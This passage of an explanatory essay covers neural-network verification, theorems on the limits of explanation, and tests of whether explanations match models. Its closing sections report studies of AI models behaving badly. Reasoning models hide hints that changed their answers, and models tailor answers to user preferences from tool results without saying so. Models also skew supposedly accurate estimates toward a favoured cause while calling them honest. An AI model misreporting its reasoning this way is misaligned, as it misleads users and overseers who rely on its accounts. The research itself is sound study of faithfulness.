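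The argument is correct, but the difficulty comes entirely from the half of the statement about complexity. A record containing a million random numbers and their sorted version is extremely complex, yet a simple program can quickly confirm that the output is in order and has the right contents. Nobody can prove that the record is complex, but complexity isn't a safety property. The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that some compliant interactions are impossible to certify. If a program can check a policy in finite time, the steps of a successful check are a proof of compliance.

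Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This makes sense only on the narrower reading, because if the theorem ruled out proofs of compliance for complex interactions, it would also rule out the attached proofs.

For some properties, such as "this program never stops", a given proof system can't prove every true case. But Hasan's theorem is about records of single interactions and doesn't involve networks. It doesn't settle whether a particular model meets its specification on every input.

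### How a solver works

Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons that compute *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). The output is *a* + *b*. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

One way is to split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, only linear arithmetic remains. If *x* is positive, *a* = *x* and *b* = 0, so the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* = 0 and *b* = −*x*, so the output is again at most 1. At *x* = 0 the output is 0, which completes the proof.

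Every extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations. The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of them by putting off the split into cases. It first solves the linear part of the problem, treating each ReLU's input and output as separate quantities that may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only when the corrections aren't working. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that this often lets the solver ignore many of the ReLUs. As a result, Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

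Bound propagation tracks ranges of values instead of splitting the problem into cases. In its simplest form, it computes the lowest and highest values that each neuron could take, layer by layer. Here *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, but it doesn't prove that the output stays below 1.5. The calculation allows for *a* and *b* both being 1, which can't happen because one of them is always zero.

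The solver can get a better bound by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. On this range, *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x*, so the output is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting.

The slack in these lines accumulates in deeper networks, so even the better bounds may be inconclusive. When they are, the solver splits a neuron or halves the input range, then recomputes the bounds for each part. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine bound propagation with this splitting and run on graphics processors.

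### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Reluplex became known for its results on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had trained 45 prototype networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, to replace a much larger lookup table. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a weak left turn. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

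Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. When researchers first tried to solve them, some took seconds, some took days and some never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186. The property holds in 139 of the problems, and an input violates it in the other 47.

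The competition's main track had 3,373 problems from 24 collections. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. The table shows some of its results.

| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label is right throughout a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
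| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turn instructions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

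How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has around 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the solver proved all 18 of its properties and only 123 of the transformers' 200. Some of the VGG-16 properties involve changes to a single pixel, which are probably too small to switch most neurons on or off. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. These transformers had only two or three layers because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the benchmark, had shrunk them to make verification easier.

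Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the competition's organisers can't confirm them. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The team that built this benchmark had removed the images for which a search could find a counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

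Verifiers can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write it over two months. Rounding can also cause errors. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use rounded numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary may be wrong for the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

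Language models are far larger than anything in the table. Even one small enough to run on a good laptop, with 8 billion weights, is 58 times the size of VGG-16 and about 100,000 times the size of the vision transformers. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. A language model also runs once for every word-piece it writes and takes each result as input to the next run, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds or thousands of connected runs.

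*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data* (2026) applies techniques used to train huge models across many processors. This relieves the memory shortage, but not the growth in the number of cases. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents certificates for pretrained transformers up to the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The certificates cover findings about a model's internal workings in a small neighbourhood of one input, not the correctness of its text. Proofs that use knowledge of a network's mechanism might go further, but *Science of Safe AI* describes strong formal bounds on language models as difficult to achieve in practice.

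### Local robustness is not correctness

Most of the image results in the table concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input leave the label unchanged. This kind of proof can rule out an attacker turning a stop sign into a speed limit by adjusting a few pixels. It doesn't show that the label is correct, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. Competition problems usually address this by starting from an image that a person has labeled and that the network labels correctly. The proof then extends that label only to nearly identical images.

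A robustness proof can have little value when a network is often wrong. The vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving that some of their labels are stable doesn't fix the errors on the other 40%. High accuracy doesn't imply robustness either. Two of the three traffic-sign networks are more than 95% accurate on German road signs, but the solver found violations in 36 of the 45 problems for the three networks and proved none.

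Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. The competition included networks of the same design, trained on the same ten-category image set to withstand different amounts of change. When trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in every pixel, the networks labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a solver certified 66% as both correct and stable. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

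Even the larger changes are tiny, and they don't resemble rain or fog. We can't formally specify that every picture of a stop sign should get the label *stop sign*, because nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels are pictures of stop signs. The sentence classifiers have a similar problem. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the solver verifies only the small network that classifies those numbers. Each verification problem covers a box that contains the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and an unusual paraphrase may fall outside it.

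The ACAS Xu properties are closer to correctness because they specify, in aviation terms, what the network must do across ranges of situations. They are still partial, since a network could satisfy all ten and give poor advice in situations that none of them covers.

### Verifying a small part of a larger system

Since solvers can handle small networks, one option is to build a large system in which a small network makes the final decision, which is close to the verified core that Floridi recommended. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies this design to robots that navigate around obstacles. A large model interprets camera images and instructions, such as which coloured area to go to. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors,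 such as distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the robot's action.

The specification is a set of rules about the sensors, such as that the robot must not move forward when something is too close in front of it. The verifier searches for regions where the small network obeys these rules for every list of numbers the large model could send. The guarantee still holds if the large model misreads an image or an instruction, so nobody has to verify or even understand the large model.

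Across four versions of the system, the verifier certified between 79% and 99.4% of the small network's possible inputs, taking between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. These certificates are weaker than the proofs at VNN-COMP because the method relies on sampling. The target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The 0.5% is a share of the certified inputs, not of the robot's time, so a robot that often encountered the unsafe inputs could be in danger more than 0.5% of the time.

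Outside the certified region, a separate program checks each action as the robot runs and replaces any that break the rules. In simulation, this eliminated all violations, which had occurred in up to 2.7% of episodes. The success rate fell by about two percentage points or less for three of the four versions, and from 80% to 68% for the one built on an off-the-shelf robot model.

Corsi and colleagues also tried the system on a physical robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the checking program, but collided in 28% of runs without it. At 95% confidence, 18 clean runs are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, so most of the assurance has to come from the verification and the runtime checks. Both depend on properly calibrated sensors and on rules that can be stated in terms of what those sensors measure. A distance sensor can detect that a table is near,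 but not that the robot is about to put a glass too close to the table's edge.

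## Theorems on what an explanation can say about a model

A verifier needs only a network's weights and a property to prove. Where verification takes too long, an explanation could help by showing which parts of the calculation matter. Several theorems limit how short and informative an explanation can be, and how little computation it can require. These theorems are narrower than they first look, and none rules out a guarantee about one particular property.

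### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function *g* that imitates the model *f*. The explanation is accurate to the extent that *g*(*x*) matches *f*(*x*). Rao measures each function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity *K*. According to the complexity gap theorem, if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *g* and *f* differ on at least one input.

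If *g* matched *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. The same argument applies to a system too short to match its specification.

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who earns over £30,000, but reverses the decision for 1,000 people picked at random from a list of a million. The explanation "it approves anyone who earns over £30,000" is short and right for 99.9% of the list. Specifying the exceptions takes about 11,400 bits, so a much shorter explanation will almost certainly be wrong about somebody.

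The theorem concerns the complexity of the function, not the size of the network. A network with a billion weights that sorted every list correctly would compute the same function as a few lines of code. Under Rao's definition, which compares only outputs, that code would be a perfect explanation of the network, whether or not the network sorted lists the same way.

A single error may not matter much, so Rao also looks at average error. The worst case is a random function, such as a table of coin tosses that gives a yes or no for each of about a million inputs. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could store 60% of the answers, give "no" for the rest, and be wrong on only about 20%. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length,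 so short explanations of random functions do have high average error.

Rao then asks how the size of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. One way to explain a model is to divide the space of inputs into cells and give one output for each cell. If the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model's output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs, staying within 0.1 of the model takes 5 cells for one input, 64 for two and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

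Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The calculation shows that a trillion cells are enough, but it doesn't show that any explanation needs that many. For example, the average of a thousand inputs meets the same smoothness condition, and the phrase "the average" explains it.

The lower bound Rao uses to complete the argument can't hold for every smooth function, because a model that always outputs 0.5 has a short, perfect explanation. Even if the bound were right, it would imply only that complexity grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Complexity does grow exponentially for the worst smooth functions, such as one where a coin toss decides whether each cell contains a small bump or a small dip.

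Explaining a model near a single input is easier. In the example above, moving up to 0.1 from a point changes the output by at most 0.1, so a single number is an accurate local explanation. Rao claims that local explanations stay short in larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each cell without storing those values. A single number is also a poor explanation by ordinary standards. A rejected applicant who learns that similar people score about 620 still doesn't know whether income raised or lowered the score.

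Finally, Rao argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand and negligible explanation error all at once, so some legal duties to explain may be impossible to meet. Rao reasons that a capable enough model is more complex than any explanation a person could follow, so every such explanation is wrong somewhere. But an explanation can be wrong somewhere and still have negligible error. For example, a model might follow a simple rule and then add random-looking digits in the seventh decimal place. However complex those digits make the model, the simple rule matches its output to within a millionth. The trilemma does hold if "unrestricted" means that developers may build any function, including tables of coin tosses, but we can infer little from that about models people would want to use.

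### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

Feature attributions give only one score per feature, so they describe much less than a full imitation of the model would. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular class of them can be uninformative about how the model behaves near the input being explained. The class includes SHAP, which averages the change in the expected output as features become known in different orders. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each feature's distance from a reference value by the model's average slope along the way, is also in the class.

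Both methods compare the input with a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a whole dataset, and both meet two conditions:

- An attribution method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of a checker.)
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

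A small example shows how such a method can mislead. Let *z* be an applicant's income in tens of thousands of pounds, with a baseline of 0, and compare two models:

*A*(*z*) = *z*

*B*(*z*) = 2*z* − 3 max(0, *z* − 2)

For an applicant with *z* = 3, both models output 3, and both output 0 at the baseline. Completeness therefore requires the income score to be 3 for both. But *B* peaks at *z* = 2 and then falls, so an extra £5,000 raises the output of *A* to 3.5 and lowers that of *B* to 2.5. An applicant who took the positive score as advice to earn more would be misled if the model were *B*. Adding separate terms for age or savings wouldn't help, because linearity keeps the income score at 3.

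A score of zero can also mislead. The model *z* − 3 max(0, *z* − 2) outputs 0 at both *z* = 0 and *z* = 3, so income gets a score of 0 even though the output is falling steeply at *z* = 3.

The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input, one can adjust the model further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have identical attributions, and no test based only on the attribution can tell them apart. In the worst case, such a test's rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms, so it does no better than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest and that the models can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

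Explanation methods might work better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on small networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature's value would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope did better on some of the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

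Their remedy is to decide exactly what you want to know and then query the model directly. For example, to find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, you can vary the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. They calculate that for ten features, about 20,000 queries would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise the queries could miss an effect between the sampled points. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits narrow questions.

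### The cost of finding an explanation

Some explanations come with a guarantee by definition. A sufficient reason, for example, is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a high income, a house and a guarantor. For an applicant who meets all three, "high income and a house" is a sufficient reason, because the lender would approve them with or without a guarantor.

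*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs. Besides sufficient reasons, it considers the smallest change that reverses a decision (here, losing two of the three conditions) and the number of approvals among all applicants who share certain features (here, three of the four combinations with a high income). In the table, "fast" means polynomial time, "hard" means NP-complete or the equivalent for proving that no counterexample exists, and "very hard" means a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

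| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Very hard |
| How many completions does the model approve? | Fast | Very hard | Very hard |

For a linear model, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find because each feature contributes a fixed amount. A program can rank the features by how much they support the decision and keep the top few. In a ReLU network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so the search has to consider many sets of features and, for each set, many values of the remaining features. The table also shows that a model people can read may still be hard to explain in one respect, since one of the questions is hard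 to answer even for decision trees.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, small sets of neurons that reproduce a network's output when everything else is switched off. Deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists for one known input is NP-complete, though running a proposed circuit is enough to check it. The problem is harder when the circuit must work for all inputs, because checking it then means showing that it fails on none of them. The search remains hard for shallow networks, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

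A more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define this as a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential for this. If switching off neurons one by one until none are left eventually changes the output, there must be a point where switching off one more neuron changes it. A binary search can find such a point in about 20 runs of a million-neuron network. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why automated methods find circuits that look faithful in tests but aren't faithful in general.

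These are all worst-case results, like the NP-completeness of verification. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues consider the evidence so far discouraging. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find individual circuits with proofs.

### Additive models

Choosing a model with a simpler structure can make provable explanations easier to compute. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds the contributions. In a neural additive model, a small neural network computes each contribution.

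Suppose a lender approves applicants whose total is at least zero, and one applicant has a total of 7. Within the range of values considered, a different income could lower the total by up to 10, different savings by up to 4 and a different address by up to 2. If income stays fixed, the total can fall only to 1, so income alone is a sufficient reason for approval. Savings alone are not, because the total could fall to −5 if only savings stayed fixed. The calculation is simple because the possible reductions add up, which they generally don't in an ordinary network.

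Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm. A verifier first bounds the largest possible loss from each feature, using only that feature's small network. The algorithm then ranks the features and uses binary search to find how many it must hold fixed. After the first stage, the number of verifier queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a thousand features need about ten. For a general network, finding the smallest sufficient reason can take exponentially many queries. A common alternative tries dropping each feature in turn. This takes one query per feature and yields a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, though a smaller one may exist.

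Some explanations are hard to compute even for additive models. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the smallest sufficient reason is fast to compute when each input has only a few possible values, or when the contributions are smooth curves made from polynomials. It is hard in general when the inputs can take any numerical value and neural networks compute the contributions. Exact Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, are fast to compute for a smooth additive model that predicts a number, but hard if the model turns that number into a yes or no.

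Additive models also lose some accuracy on tasks where features interact. If a drug is dangerous only when taken with another, a sum of separate contributions can't represent the danger exactly. Such interactions occur almost everywhere in language. For example, the effect of "not" depends on the words around it.

### Guarantees without a full explanation

It is tempting to conclude that if nobody can fully explain a complex model, nobody can prove anything about it. A simple counterexample is a network followed by a clamp. Let *h* be any network that outputs a number, and define

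*f*(*x*) = min(1, max(0, *h*(*x*)))

The clamp replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, so *f*(*x*) is always between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't use the weights of *h*, and it holds even if *f* is so complex that every short explanation of it is wrong on many inputs. Rao's theorem limits explanations that reproduce all of a model's behaviour, whereas this proof establishes one fact about the model.

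The guarantee is weak because *f* can satisfy it and still be badly wrong. If *f* is meant to give the probability of rain, it could output 1 before every dry day. The clamp also works without explaining the network, so it shows that guarantees don't require explanations.

The same shortcut works for richer outputs if a program can test the property quickly and always has an acceptable replacement when the test fails. The table gives examples.

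| Output | A final step can enforce | A final step can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | Every quotation appears word for word in a given book | The argument is fair |
| Code | The program stops within ten seconds | The program does what the user had in mind |
| Image | The size and colour range are right | The picture looks like a horse |
| Staff rota | Nobody works two shifts in a row | The staff will find it reasonable |

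The properties in the right-hand column lack a precise specification. Other properties have one but are hard to test. For example, a program's right answer on every input can be defined precisely, but Rice's theorem rules out a test that always determines whether the program gives it. A time limit guarantees that the program stops, but not that it finishes its work. Replacements can also fail. Deleting a shift from the rota stops anyone working two shifts in a row, but may leave a ward without a nurse, and with too few staff no rota can meet both requirements.

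Some properties compare the model's answers to different inputs, such as the requirement that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. A final step that processes one answer at a time can't enforce this, but a developer can guarantee it by leaving that field out of the model's input. The model might still infer sex from other fields. Proving this property for a finished model that takes the field as input is much harder. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that checking whether one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete for a decision rule in the form of a compact logic circuit, even with only two possible decisions.

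Knowing a model's structure can make such a check feasible. Simas examined a digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could establish this without running every input because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions that each have a single prediction.

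When neither a final step nor a restricted input is enough, a partial explanation may still support a proof if someone can bound what it leaves out. Suppose a model outputs *x* + *r*(*x*), where *r* is a complicated network clamped between 0 and 0.1. The explanation "the output is roughly *x*" may be wrong on almost every input, as Rao's theorem allows, but it is never wrong by more than 0.1. This proves that the output exceeds 0.5 whenever *x* does. The clamp guarantees the bound in this example, but in an ordinary trained network someone would have to prove a bound from the weights.

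## Experiments on whether explanations match the model and help people

Researchers can test an explanation on examples even when nobody can prove how much it differs from the model. Some experiments compare explanations with what a network does. Others give explanations to people and record whether those people accept fewer wrong answers. Both kinds of experiment have had successes, but an explanation that does well in one kind may fail in the other.

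### Randomising the weights

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. It highlights the pixels that supposedly most affected the network's output, such as those showing the beak in a photograph of a bird. Researchers used to judge these maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a stricter test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change too.

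They ran the test on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that recognise digits and items of clothing. Gradient maps, which show how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, changed a lot. So did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient, but discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Its maps and those of a hybrid called Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network.

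With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation. But the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, had almost no relation to the original signs once the top layers were random. The outline remains visible in the map because the method multiplies by the pixel values, and someone judging by eye could mistake that outline for an explanation.

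Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its arbitrary label.

Tests like these can rule out a method but can't show that it works. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because different weights would give different dots.

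### Planting the right answer

To confirm that an attribution is right, researchers need to already know what the network relies on. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) built test cases that meet this need from cartoon birds with separate parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. They removed one part at a time and measured how much the network's output changed, which gave that part's true importance. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the altered images resembled ones the network was trained on.

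The experiments used black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, and time series of the distance from each bird's centre to points around its outline. They also included a network trained on a table with three numerical features. The scores below measure how closely each method's importance scores overlapped with the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
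|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the slope of the output for each feature | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the slope between a baseline and the input | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares the neurons' activity with that for a baseline | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | Averages the effect of adding a feature to various others | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | Hides random parts of the input | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
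| LIME | Fits a simple model to the outputs near the input | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP (two versions) | Applies SHAP to stretches of time | – | 0.39–0.42 | – |
| LORE | Learns decision rules near the input | – | – | 0.78 |

No method did well on all the data it was tried on. Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. On silhouettes, the gradient method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.43, so it did well on some images and very badly on others. KernelSHAP scored near zero on time series, possibly because it treats each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

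The choice of score also matters. Another score measures whether the important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. On silhouettes, LIME scored highest, at 0.93, while the gradient method scored 0.50, no better than chance. LIME begins by cutting the image into patches, which separates the bird from the background. This let it find the bird, but it often failed to pick out the parts that mattered.

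The benchmark's design nearly guarantees the gradient method's high score of 0.98 on the table. The benchmark defines a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature drops by a hundredth of its range. A gradient is the rate of change over very small steps, so it measures almost the same thing. Integrated Gradients measures how the output differs from its value at a baseline of zero. It could measure this difference perfectly and still get a low score on this benchmark.

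Removing one part at a time can also understate a part's importance. Suppose a network recognises a species if it detects either a hooked beak or a forked tail. When a bird has both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the benchmark would give both an importance of zero even though the decision depends on them.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants either-or rules like these, and rules that require two triggers at once, in 86 test cases for language-based decision models. It checks whether each model follows the rules, since a planted rule is the right explanation only if the model follows it. Four models with between 4 and 27 billion weights followed the rules in 88 to 97% of tests. A model with 0.8 billion weights followed the either-or rules but failed on those that required two triggers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes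 a similar precaution for text classifiers. Researchers insert a known shortcut word and confirm that the classifier uses it before testing whether an attribution ranks it near the top.

Comparing an explanation with the words people mark as important is a poor test of whether it matches the model, because the model may have relied on different words. Attribution methods that do well on automatic measures often miss the words that people mark as evidence.

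*AGOP-IxG* (2026) likewise found no single best method across its tests on tabular data, and warns against choosing one by reputation. These uneven results are unsurprising given the theorem that two models with opposite local behaviour can have identical attributions. Planted benchmarks can show that a method recovers a particular kind of importance from a particular network, but not that it will do the same for a hospital's model, which has no planted answer to check against.

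### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Language models can also generate written explanations of their answers. Reasoning models generate a chain of thought, a series of written steps, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and several research groups have tested whether it is accurate.

In the usual test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, the prompt includes a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the models in that experiment switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged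 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Earlier that year, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on a similar test, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young then repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models with public weights and got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The three published rates for DeepSeek-R1 therefore range from 39% to 75%. Young suggests that they differ because the later experiment used more explicit hints and broader scoring, and because the hosted version of the model may have changed.

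In Young's experiment, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times across 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted very little of the difference. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer, and some altered answers will match the hinted option by chance.

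Young scored the reasoning in two ways. One used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
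| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labels this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint arises because the two methods count different things as an acknowledgement. A word search counts reasoning that mentions the professor in passing and then justifies C on other grounds, even though that reasoning doesn't tell the reader why the answer changed. Overall, the two methods gave 69.7% and 82.6%.

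By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer, which is all most users read, mentioned it in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Preferences that arrive through tools

Multiple-choice hints are artificial, and a model working as an agent gets much of its information from emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location and form of a cue matter. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or, with identical wording, in the result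 of a tool call. The leanings were either stated in a plain summary, such as "the user is conservative", or implied by raw material such as emails.

Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the extra information. Among the answers that matched the user's preference, they measured how often the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the message, and less common when the preference was implied than when it was stated. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

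The largest gaps may overstate the problem. OLMo's answers also followed the preference less often when it came through a tool, so a larger share of those matches may have been coincidences, with no tailoring to disclose. But in every model, the share of all answers that matched the preference without stating a decision to tailor was higher with tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Asking for disclosure did not reliably fix this. When the models were told to name the source of every relevant piece of information and how it shaped the answer, the gap in undisclosed tailoring narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common for preferences in the user's message.

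### Biases that come from the model's own preferences

Hint tests have become less useful for the most capable models, because these models often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for cases where a model seems to prefer one outcome. In one test, the user asks for an accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user says that an estimate above a threshold will lead to a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Half the prompts swap the two causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when no donation is mentioned, so unbiased estimates should favor the good cause about half the time.

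Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side that helped the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning started at 54 million, then moved to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. Reasoning from Gemini and Qwen models was often more open, and sometimes stated outright that the estimate should help the good cause.

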